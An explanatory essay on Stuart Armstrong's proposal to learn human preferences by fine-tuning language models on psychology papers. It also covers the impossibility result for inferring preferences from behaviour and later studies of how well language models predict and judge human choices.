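# Learning human preferences from real and hypothetical psychology research papers

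## Why can behaviour alone not show what a person prefers?

In October 2021 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed fine-tuning a language model (a program trained on a huge body of text to predict how a text continues) on psychology papers. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Given the description and results of a psychology experiment, the model would write the authors' comments on them, including whether the behaviour shows a bias or a preference.

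Armstrong wanted this because a machine that helps people has to find out what they want, and the two obvious sources of evidence can conflict. These are what people say (their stated preferences) and what they choose (their revealed preferences). In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford imagines talking at length about his taste in music while a listener opens his Spotify account and finds 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the last year. Revealed preference has high status in economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson even defined preference by choice, without reference to mental states, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy economists have largely not adopted that definition.

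Choices mislead too, because people make mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, and did not prefer losing sleep and missing the deadline. Psychologists call this common error the planning fallacy. A bias in this sense is a systematic error, one that goes in the same direction each time, so more observations do not average it out.

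In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each action or outcome a numerical value, and the machine learns to act in ways that earn a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and infers a reward function that represents what the person wants. Standard methods assume that the person acts optimally, or optimally with some noise. In the common "Boltzmann" version, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so good actions are likely and bad ones are occasional random errors. The planning fallacy is a systematic error, and a method that treats it as random can be wrong about what the student wants.

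### Any reward function fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (NeurIPS 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a person's preferences can be inferred from behaviour when nobody knows in advance how rational the person is. They split the person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which is the process, rational or not, that turns R into behaviour. The output is the policy, π, which describes what the person would do in every situation. So p(R) = π, and p contains all the person's biases.

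An observer can see at most a person's policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person any longer would teach nothing new. The observer must then work back from π to the planner p and the reward function R, but far too many pairs fit. The proof, which the paper calls trivial, pairs any reward function, even one that rewards stubbing toes, with a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given. Every such pair fits the behaviour perfectly.

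Three such pairs matter for what follows. The paper calls them degenerate, because they fit the behaviour while explaining nothing about it:

- An *indifferent planner*, which produces π regardless, with a reward function of zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- A *greedy planner*, which takes whatever action scores highest right now, with a reward function that gives 1 to the action π prescribes and 0 to every other. The person wants to do exactly what they do.
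- An *anti-greedy planner*, which takes the lowest-scoring action, with the negative of that same reward function.

Every pair of a planner p and a reward function R, even a sensible one, also has a reversed counterpart (−p, −R) that yields the same policy. The reversed planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so −p acts on −R exactly as p acts on R. A person who competently pursues what they want therefore behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and always acts against their own wants.

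In an invented example, someone bids 20 for a box of chocolates after hearing the number 20, and 35 after hearing the number 80. Psychologists would call this anchoring bias, the influence of an irrelevant number on a price, and have found it in real experiments. Under this interpretation, the chocolates are worth 20 to the bidder, and the planner gives a quarter of the weight to the number heard: ¾ × 20 + ¼ × 80 = 35.

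The bidder could instead be perfectly rational and enjoy bidding near numbers they have just heard. Suppose their reward falls by three times the squared distance between the bid and 20, plus the squared distance between the bid and the number heard. The best bid is then also 20 after hearing 20 and 35 after hearing 80. Reversing that reward function, so that the bidder wants to be as far as possible from both numbers, gives the same bids if their planner reliably picks the worst one available. Further trials cannot separate the three accounts, because they all predict the same bid for any number heard, such as 25 after hearing 40.

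The explanations of the bidder's behaviour lead to different bids only when a machine bids on the person's behalf. Suppose bids can range from 0 to 100 and the last number the person heard was 80. A machine using the anchoring bias explanation bids 20. One using the explanation that the person likes nearby numbers bids 35, and one using the reversed explanation bids 100.

The helper could ask the bidder, but the answer would also be behaviour, and the policy already includes everything the bidder would say. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) illustrates this with a dishonest politician's speech, which nobody should take as literal information. If the bidder says "I was swayed by the number", that might be a sincere report or just a noise they make after auctions, and their behaviour alone can't show which.

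Knowing only a person's behaviour puts no useful limit on the damage a helper could do. Regret is the gap between the best total reward available and the total a policy earns. Using a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Behaviour excludes no reward function, so the helper cannot rule that one out.

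Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no choices, which is harmless. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which adding a suitably discounted bonus for arriving in a state and subtracting the same bonus on leaving it does not change the behaviour of a perfectly rational agent. Watching such an agent in enough different environments resolves this ambiguity, but not the one between planner and reward function, because assumptions about an unknown planner can be adjusted to fit whatever the agent does in the new environments.

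### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The main result of the 2018 paper is that Occam's razor does not solve this problem. Scientists choose a simple curve from the infinitely many that pass through any set of points, and the same approach would work here if a sensible account of a person were simpler than the silly ones. One reviewer thought this result was the paper's real novelty, given how close the other half came to Everitt's theorem (NeurIPS, 2018).

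The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. In any pair that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function generates the policy, π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. The degenerate pairs add very little to π. For example, a planner that outputs π whatever the reward, paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere, takes only a few more symbols to describe than π alone. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant, c, of the simplest pair that fits. The reversed pair adds only two minus signs to the original, so those two pairs are also equally simple to within c.

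Both results are proved on the condition that the programming language is "reasonable". The condition is needed because program length depends on the language, and someone could design one in which the sensible pair is written "0" and every rival takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the few operations that build the silly pairs (applying a planner, flipping the signs, attaching a zero) never add more than c to the length. They leave it to intuition how small c has to be.

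Conjecture 9 of the paper is that the sensible pair is longer than the silly ones. It is unproven, and the case for it is informal, partly because an exact definition of "sensible" would already come close to solving the problem. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias and account for details such as why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to take a position on many questions where people's judgements vary. Several thousand years of argument about rationality have produced no short method for working out what people want from what they do.

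These arguments are only suggestive. A sensible pair of planner and reward function could be very complex and still give the shortest description of the policy, because human behaviour is complex too. If people really do act by wanting things and then planning, the shortest program for their behaviour might include both steps. The same NeurIPS reviewer complained that the draft assumed the extra complexity without justifying it, but found the reply convincing and raised the score.

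The conjecture matters less than one might expect. If it is true, a search for the simplest explanation will favour a silly pair. Even if it is false, the sensible pair has nearly the same complexity as the silly ones and its own negative. The size of the difference depends on c, for which the paper gives no value. Under a prior that halves a program's probability for each extra bit, a difference of twenty bits changes the probability by a factor of about a million. But two minus signs add little to a program's length in any ordinary language, and it would be odd to let a person's welfare depend on them.

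An appendix to the paper shows that versions of the degenerate pairs remain under measures of complexity that also count a program's running time. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would rule out the three pairs listed above, but would probably allow others that divide the complexity more evenly.

### Normative assumptions

Normative assumptions would let us choose between explanations that fit a person's behaviour equally well. These are assumptions about what a person values, or what counts as rational, that we cannot learn from behaviour alone. Two examples are "people are at least roughly rational" and "anchoring is a mistake".

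An experiment by Shah and colleagues happens to show how much inferred preferences can depend on such an assumption. Simulated agents with various biases moved around small grids in search of reward, and a neural network tried to learn their planner and their reward functions together from 8,000 demonstrations. When the network started from a planner that imitated a perfectly rational agent, acting on the rewards it inferred earned, on average, 86% of the maximum. Without that starting point, the figure was less than 3%. Yet when the networks predicted a rational demonstrator's moves on new grids, the one without that starting point got 72% right, against 64% for the other. These were toy worlds with no people in them, but the result is what the theorem would lead one to expect, since the network that predicted behaviour better was worse at inferring the rewards behind it.

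People constantly judge each other's motives and irrational behaviour, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the impossibility result applies to human brains as much as to computers, so people who agree about who is being irrational must share some normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

In Armstrong's essay *Three anchorings*, a person will pay more for chocolates after thinking of a high number, more if the seller is polite than if the seller is very rude, and more if the chocolates are delicious than if they are disgusting. He did not run the last two as experiments, but their results are easy to predict. Almost everyone calls the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the taste a preference, while the effect of rudeness could be called either. In all three cases, changing one detail changes the price, so people must be using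 something besides the behaviour to tell a bias from a preference.

Earlier work specified by hand what counts as a human failing. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models two such failings, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which makes a reward seem more valuable as it gets close. Someone who discounts this way prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives. In the paper's running example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but eats at a donut shop she passes on the way.

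The method then uses the observed routes to calculate a probability for each combination of tastes, beliefs and discounting. In one test, an agent ate donuts in two of three episodes, but the model still gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% also thought the agent preferred the café. According to a model without the discounting, the agent preferred donuts.

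This improves on counting visits, but it assumes an answer to the harder question of whether the pull of a nearby donut is a temptation or a preference. Before they had any data, Evans and colleagues decided to assign that pull to the planner, as temptation, rather than to the reward function, as a liking for donuts on impulse. Most people would agree with them, and the paper uses that agreement to check its results, so the same shared assumptions shape both the model and the test.

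The method also doesn't help with a bias that nobody has thought to write down, and assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues imagine a machine that attributes the graduate student's late nights to hyperbolic discounting. It might infer that the student enjoys them, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

Researchers still model particular biases, as in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), and the 2018 result still holds. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) assumes that behaviour underdetermines reward without a correct account of how the two are connected. Researchers can infer less about preferences when they make weaker assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that the person learns well enough to have little regret in the long run. In general, this is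 enough to identify the person's favourite action in each state, but not how the other actions compare. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes the same problem among users of AI systems, where a passive observer cannot tell a biased user from an unbiased one in a rescaled environment.

Inferring preferences from behaviour requires normative assumptions, but writing them all out by hand looks hopeless. In 2020 Armstrong hoped that a few labelled examples of biases and preferences might teach a machine enough about these concepts to understand everything else people have written about them, including psychology papers. He also saw that this could fail, because psychologists write for readers who already know roughly what a preference is. A machine that lacks the concept may learn nothing from their papers except that a human wrote them.

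## What did Armstrong propose to do with psychology papers?

Armstrong published the proposal on 6 October 2021, after a conversation with Matija Franklin, a behavioural scientist, and Rebecca Gorman, who had helped him with several earlier posts. It relies on people's judgements of themselves and each other, which he had for some years thought the most promising source of normative assumptions. His 2019 research agenda looked for a person's preferences in their mental models, where they imagine a situation and judge one outcome better than another, and planned to combine these preferences into a single utility function. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he explained that people prefer whichever option they model as better at a given moment.

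Those judgements are hard for a machine to use. Suppose the bidder from the last section offers 35 for the chocolates after hearing the number 80, and a friend mutters "how silly". To learn from this, an algorithm has to identify the bid as an action and the remark as a reaction to it. It has to work out that the friend was calling the bid irrational, not complaining about the chocolates. Then it has to treat the friend's verdict as correct, as an image classifier treats the label "cat" on a training photograph. The scene gives the algorithm no basis for that last step, because the friend's remark is just more behaviour.

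Psychology papers already contain most of this. Researchers describe in words what people did and what they think it shows. Armstrong called this a shortcut to part of the process. Whoever builds the training set still has to do the other part, which is deciding to treat the researchers' judgements as labels. That decision is itself a normative assumption, and it covers many separate judgements without anyone having to write them out.

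Armstrong had been moving towards this idea since March 2021, when he argued that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour, so the missing information must come from somewhere else. In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, for instance, a bidder values their favourite chocolate at €40 and another at €30, but is also prone to anchoring, so taste and bias both affect the same bid. Armstrong suggested that if a machine already understood human concepts, it might be enough to point it to a collection of psychology research and tell it to treat the contents as roughly true.

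### Turning a paper into a training example

Armstrong proposed first dividing each paper into the experiment, the results and the authors' commentary. He noted that the commentary might be in the abstract, the introduction or the conclusion, or spread across all of them. The next step is to fine-tune a language model to write the commentary from the experiment and the results alone. Armstrong had in mind GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, or one of its successors. The last step is to give the model a description of a new situation and have it write the commentary.

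His example was a classic anchoring experiment from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec. They showed 55 MBA students six products with an average retail price of about $70, without telling them any prices. The students said whether they would buy each product for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, then stated the most they would pay for it. Each student had a chance of actually buying one product, under rules that made it best to state their true maximum.

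The last two digits of a social security number have nothing to do with the value of a keyboard. Yet students whose numbers were above the median stated prices 57% to 107% higher than the rest. The differences between the top and bottom fifths were larger still:

| Product | Average price, lowest fifth of numbers | Average price, highest fifth of numbers | Correlation between number and price |
|---|---|---|---|
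| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 0.42 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 0.52 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 0.33 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 0.33 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 0.32 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 0.42 |

All six correlations were statistically significant. A training example made from this experiment might look like this, in paraphrase:

- Input: 55 students considered buying six products for the last two digits of their social security numbers, then stated the most they would pay. Those with high numbers stated much higher prices. More than 95% of the students priced the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one.
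- Target: The students did not have personal values for these ordinary products, or could not retrieve them. They did know which product of each kind they valued more.

This target differs slightly from the one Armstrong described. In his summary, Ariely and colleagues comment that the students used an irrational "anchoring and adjustment" heuristic, in which people start from a number and then move away from it. In the paper, they decline to choose between psychological explanations of anchoring. They call the influence of the number "normatively irrelevant", which is the kind of judgement Armstrong wanted, but they conclude that people often have no settled valuation for the number to distort. Once people have named a first price, they keep their later prices consistent with it, which makes them look as if they had stable preferences all along.

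The difference would matter to a machine bidding on someone's behalf. In the last section, the machine using the anchoring explanation bid 20, the bidder's supposed true price. If Ariely and colleagues are right, there may be no such price. A model that had learned to comment as they do could report which wine a person likes better, but little about what either is worth.

Another experiment in the same paper fits this interpretation. Ninety students considered an amount made from three digits of their social security numbers, then said how much money they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average and those with low numbers for $3.55. The students then ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and their numbers had no detectable effect on the ranking. A label of "bias" or "preference" would leave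 all this out, which is a reason to train on the commentary itself.

Dividing up real papers would take some care. Three of the six experiments in *Coherent Arbitrariness* end with a paragraph that begins "In summary", so a single paper could yield several examples. But the authors introduce the first experiment by saying they will use irrelevant factors to influence people's valuations. If such sentences stayed in the input, the model could learn to copy the verdict instead of making its own judgment.

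### Three links

Armstrong drew the proposal as a diagram with three coloured arrows:

- The *blue* link goes from a situation to a description of it in words. Someone hears a number and bids for chocolates, and the machine has to produce a sentence that says so.
- The *red* link goes from that description to a judgement, also in words, such as "the number biased the bid".
- The *green* link goes from the words of the judgement to what they mean, so that "bias" stands for actual biases.

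Fine-tuning on papers teaches only the red link, from text to text. Armstrong thought this alone would solve a large part of the problem. The other two links involve grounding, or connecting words to the things they stand for.

Armstrong expected the green link to be fairly easy, since it only requires pointing out that words such as "values", "biases" and "preferences" mean values, biases and preferences. Though this sounds circular, it could work if the machine has already formed concepts close to the human ones and only needs to be told that the words refer to them. It wouldn't help a machine that lacks those concepts.

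The blue link seemed harder to him, especially for imagined situations. He still considered it an empirical matter, because the question is how a human would describe the situation, and a machine can train on the many descriptions humans have written.

But people's descriptions are selective, and what they include can determine whether a behaviour is judged to be a bias. "She heard a random number and then bid 35" suggests a bias, while "she bid 35 for her favourite chocolates" does not. Armstrong had used this kind of selection in a toy model from 2019, in which an agent pays £3 instead of £1 for a chocolate bar in two cases: when the bar contains nuts, and when a film has just shown someone spinning a wheel and getting £100 instead of a penny. One part of the agent models the situation and requests a price from another part, mentioning the nuts but not the wheel. Armstrong then added the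 normative assumption that anything left out of the request is irrelevant to the agent's reward, so the effect of the nuts counts as a preference and the effect of the wheel as a bias. People may make similar choices about what matters when they describe a situation, so some of the judging could happen in the blue link, before the model trained on psychology papers receives any text.

### Hypothetical papers

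Armstrong's title covers hypothetical papers as well as real ones. In the text, he wrote that the model could assess descriptions of "experiments or situations", and he mentioned hypothetical situations as a difficulty for the blue link. Presumably, a hypothetical paper describes an experiment nobody has run, and the model supplies the commentary its authors would have written.

Two of the chocolate cases in *Three anchorings*, the rude seller and the disgusting taste, are already experiments of this kind. Someone could write up each case as a method and results and have the model comment. The rude seller is the better test because it is debatable. Rudeness doesn't affect the quality of the chocolates, but it may be reasonable to consider it when dealing with other people. A model that gave a confident verdict on it would be a poor guide to what people think. Armstrong wrote that once AI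 systems can work out differences like these, inverse reinforcement learning of human preferences can begin.

Hypothetical papers would matter because psychologists have studied only a tiny fraction of the situations in which a machine might have to act. In the Future of Life Institute interview, though, Armstrong said that people have never considered most situations and so have no preferences about them yet. He considered this the hardest feature of human values, and thought it relatively easy to deal with people contradicting themselves, changing their minds and being open to manipulation. His example was a dubious politician who wins an election and starts to behave in authoritarian ways. People might see this as tyranny they should resist, or as ordinary democracy they should put up with until the next vote. A language model could write a fluent commentary on such a case even if people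 had no settled judgement for it to report.

Armstrong supplied the results in the chocolate cases, but if the model had to invent them, any mistake about what people would do could carry over into the judgement of why they did it.

### How many labels would it take?

A model might write "this shows a bias" in all the right places in its training data and still use the phrase differently elsewhere. The 2020 plan to label a few examples carried the same risk. Armstrong described an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for it. In both, the algorithm generalises from the examples to its own categories, which he wrote as preferences\*, beliefs\* and biases\*. These are close to what people mean by the words in the optimistic scenario, but in the pessimistic one they fit the labelled examples and go wrong beyond them. More examples would extend the fit only a little further. A smarter algorithm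 would not help, because the examples do not determine where the boundaries between categories lie.

In the 2020 proposal, the labels came first and were supposed to make the papers intelligible. The 2021 proposal starts with the papers and adds the labels at the end, with the green link. This order is possible because a language model can predict text without already having a concept of preference, so the concept is no longer needed in order to learn it from the papers. The pessimistic scenario could still come true, though, because the model's concept of bias might differ from the human one.

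One reason for pessimism is that biases have little in common. Armstrong pointed out that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. The brain also reuses its parts, so moral feelings about purity draw on the emotion of disgust. In August 2021, five weeks before the proposal, he made the related point that biases differ in mathematical type. Prejudice, in the sense of an instinctive reaction that a person would rather not have, has the same form as a preference. Weakness of will changes the weights of existing preferences, favouring the short-term ones. Availability bias gives some relevant information too much weight, and bounded rationality limits how many consequences of a decision a person works out.

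All of these can be written as features of the planner, but a programmer would need a different operation to remove each one. A model that produces text avoids this problem at first, because the word "bias" covers them all. The problem returns when a machine has to act on the commentary, which requires identifying exactly what to correct.

An observer who could look inside a person's brain would still need labels. In a follow-up to the two scenarios, Armstrong distinguished three levels of access to an agent. *Black-box* access lets an observer find out what the agent would do in any situation. *White-box* access also lets the observer see the algorithm that produces the behaviour. *Structured white-box* access adds labels that identify which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. One commenter compared the three levels to having a compiled program,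 its source code with every name replaced by a random string, and its source code with sensible names.

The code does not determine the labels, since someone could swap "beliefs" and "preferences" and the diagram would keep the same shape. Choosing the simplest option works well for inferring an algorithm from behaviour, but not for attaching the labels, where it tends to favour something close to the indifferent planner of the 2018 paper. Armstrong concluded that people have to supply the labels explicitly, in statements such as "this behaviour shows a bias" or "red faces and shouting denotes anger". Psychology papers contain many statements of the first kind.

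Another commenter doubted that the concept of a preference is so hard to find. It is easier to explain what happens when hockey teams switch ends if you keep what each team wants separate from how it plays, so a machine trying to predict people might discover preferences for itself. Armstrong replied that humans may find this separation simple only because they have a theory of mind, the ability to model what others think and want, and that a machine without one might not. He allowed that such a machine might still find it simple, and thought the question worth investigating empirically. Language models are a favourable case for the commenter's side, because they learn from text by people who have a theory of mind.

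### What came of the proposal

A few months earlier, Armstrong had planned to study the same question without any text. In *AI Safety Research Project Ideas* (May 2021), Evans and Armstrong invited students to build simulated agents with preferences and biases, and to train a classifier to identify the preferences using various true assumptions about the agents. They wanted to find out which assumptions work best and how many are necessary. Another project on the list concerned a danger that also applies to the psychology papers. To give a machine normative assumptions, programmers have to teach it about people, and this knowledge might increase its power faster than it improves its aims. For example, a model that can recognise anchoring in any situation could presumably also use it to get someone to accept a higher price.

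Armstrong (2021) listed the psychology papers as the fifth of six small projects in *AI Safety Subprojects*. He wanted problems that machine learning researchers would recognise and find interesting, with solutions that might extend to larger questions of AI safety. The sixth project, on a simple video game called CoinRun, did lead to a publication. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to head for that end instead of for the coin. A second agent, which used a method called the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation and kept learning on new levels without reward information, generalised to the correct goal.

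The psychology project seems to have produced no published results and no model fine-tuned on psychology papers, although Armstrong later tried GPT-3 on judgements of this kind. The post drew no comments on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research.

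## Can language models now make these judgements?

Armstrong tried GPT-3 on such judgements in response to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had questioned whether the impossibility result matters in practice. Russell's example was a game that Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won against the Deep Blue computer in 1997. Kasparov's moves alone are consistent with the theory that he was trying to lose and failed, but Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to believe this.

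Armstrong replied around the start of 2023, in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*. He agreed that it would be absurd to say Kasparov was trying to lose and failing, but argued that only the context makes it absurd. People do sometimes try to lose and fail. When Armstrong played chess against his young daughter, he tried to lose without making it obvious, and sometimes won anyway because she missed the opportunity he had left her. A machine does not automatically understand what the context means. Real dollars and Monopoly dollars, for example, are both coloured pieces of paper, and nothing in the paper itself makes one worth more.

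### From behaviour to goals

Armstrong thought language models could supply the missing context, because they have absorbed so many human descriptions of it. He told GPT-3 that Kasparov, playing Deep Blue for a $700,000 prize, had moved a queen to d3 when d4 would have been better, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3's answer was that he definitely did, and it mentioned the money and the prestige. When Armstrong kept the move but changed the opponent to Kasparov's young daughter, the answer was that Kasparov probably cared more about encouraging her than about winning.

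Armstrong concluded from this and a few similar examples that language models can turn descriptions of behaviour into descriptions of goals. According to the impossibility result, behaviour alone is not enough for this step. He cautioned that the model's words might not mean what people mean by them.

The test was easy because the second prompt said that Kasparov was trying to encourage his daughter to play, which revealed most of the answer, and both prompts pointed out the better move. Still, the same move led to two different, sensible judgements of what the player wanted.

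One commenter got the same results from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The original model, davinci, gave a huge range of creative but unhelpful answers. Davinci may simply have been bad at answering questions, since it was trained to continue text, so the comparison doesn't show whether the sensible judgements came from the human feedback. If they did, the normative assumptions belong partly to the people OpenAI chose to give that feedback. The commenter pointed out that OpenAI had not published details of the feedback.

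Another commenter, apparently a co-author of Armstrong's, suggested using a language model to predict what people will do from descriptions of what they want, then searching for the goals that make a person's observed behaviour most likely. A second system could then learn to achieve those goals better than the person does. Armstrong replied that the model already infers goals directly from behaviour. The commenter thought direct inference unreliable, because writers seldom explain what a person's behaviour shows about their goals, and their explanations are often wrong or incomplete.

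The inverted model would serve as what the 2018 paper calls the planner. That would rule out the reversed account of the chocolate bidder, unless the model predicted that people reliably pick the worst bid. Further observations would also help, because nobody could keep adjusting the planner to fit them. The commenter saw other difficulties, such as turning a goal written in English into something an algorithm can maximise. If the model is wrong about how people choose, the goals it infers will be wrong too.

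Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested models in both directions. For the forward direction, they asked models what a participant would choose in 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. They compared the predictions with people's real choices and with a simple rational rule, choosing the gamble with the highest expected value (the sum of each payoff times its probability).

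For the inverse direction, they adapted an earlier experiment in which people ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for a particular sweet. Taking that sweet alone instead of two others together is strong evidence of a liking, while taking it when nothing else is on offer is almost none. The table gives the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

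| Model | Predicted choices and people's real choices | Predicted choices and highest expected value | Model's inferences and people's inferences about sweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with highest expected value, so the models predicted far more rational choices than people made. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were closer to the humans' actual choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed not to use the probabilities at all.

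The models' inferences about sweets were much better, because the models had learned how people judge each other rather than how people behave. Psychologists already knew that people, like the models, treat others as rational when interpreting their choices, even though they are less rational when they choose for themselves.

That is fairly good news for Armstrong, who wanted the judgements. But the experiment with sweets didn't test whether the participants could detect a bias. If a bidder offered 35 after hearing the number 80, a model that makes the everyday assumption that people are rational could infer that the chocolates are worth 35. Psychology papers might help because they record cases where that assumption fails.

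These models date from 2024, and later ones are much more capable. In the table, though, the more capable models mostly assumed that people were more rational, so greater capability alone may not correct the error. *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are* (Priyadarshini) reports a similar finding about people in strategic situations.

### From experiment to behaviour

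The obvious way to correct a model that expects people to be too rational is to train it on what they actually did. Binz, Akata and colleagues did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), using a dataset they collected called Psych-101. It describes 160 psychology experiments choice by choice in ordinary English, covering 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. In a typical entry, someone repeatedly picks one of two slot machines, and the text records each choice and how many points it won or lost.

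They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and called the result Centaur. The training counted only the model's errors in predicting the participants' responses. Armstrong's version would have put the responses in the input and trained the model on what the psychologists wrote about them.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to these people's choices was about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama without the fine-tuning and 57% for cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat those specialised models in all but one of the experiments that compared them. It also did better than Llama on experiments outside its training data, including a familiar task retold with magic carpets instead of spaceships, a gambling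 task with a third option, and logical reasoning problems.

Researchers disagree about how much Centaur understands the experiments. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu) found that much of its advantage comes from patterns in a participant's earlier choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models when the text contained no task at all, but it lost to them on other tasks when it didn't have the history of choices.

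In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order always to answer J. Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices better than the specialised models did. This is weaker evidence that Centaur ignores instructions than it looks, because the text also showed that participants did not always answer J, and a good predictor should take that into account. A more worrying result is that Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks when the researchers removed everything except the choices. Centaur did best with the proper instructions, so it made some use of them.

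*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which Centaur made a whole series of choices on its own. In one task, the first option pays off 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. People notice after several rounds and switch. A rule that repeats the previous choice can predict most of a person's choices in this task, but it never switches when it makes the choices itself. Centaur predicted simulated learners better than Llama did, but its own behaviour adapted less, and in some runs it never switched.

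Binz and colleagues also let Centaur act alone on a task about when to explore unfamiliar options, and reported that its scores and exploration were close to people's. Namazova and colleagues ran the same task and examined how choices changed with the number of rounds remaining. Centaur didn't show the human pattern, so a model can evidently have a similar average score to people while behaving quite differently. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues also found considerable differences between Centaur and people in short-term memory and reaction times.

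Other researchers have asked models to predict the result of an experiment instead of each person's choices. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 survey experiments and had it simulate the answers of representative Americans. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real effects, at least as high as that of human forecasters' predictions.

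The team later published an expanded version in *Nature*. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4 often ranked treatments well but estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones. A machine that made this error when correcting for a bias would overcorrect. Hearing 80 added 15 to the chocolate bid, so a machine that doubled this effect would subtract 30 and value the chocolates at 5 instead of 20.

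Fine-tuning helps with this task too. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. On studies not included in the training data, its predictions were 26% closer to the real distribution of answers than before this training.

Models do worse in the areas where a helper might most need guidance. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, but found experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas much harder to predict. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, showed that models which predict behaviour from task descriptions can be badly wrong in new conditions, sometimes reversing the true relationship.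 Predicting a particular person is harder still. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports that "digital twins", AI models of particular individuals, do not yet reproduce those individuals' views.

Even if all these problems were solved and a future Centaur predicted every choice that anyone would make, it would contain each person's policy, π. By the impossibility result, that policy doesn't determine whether the chocolate bidder is biased or simply prefers nearby numbers.

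Some of Centaur's critics make a related point about psychology. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that if researchers compare only outputs, a system that thinks and one that does not could score equally well. Armstrong would need the mechanism these critics want, as well as labels for its parts.

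A complete policy would include what psychologists write when they interpret an experiment, so a good enough predictor could produce the commentary Armstrong wanted. Someone would still have to decide to treat that commentary as a label.

### From results to commentary

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of Armstrong's task, in which a model reads an experiment's methods and results and writes the commentary, and researchers compare it with what the authors wrote. His own prompts were closer to this task than most later work, but they described single events and asked about goals.

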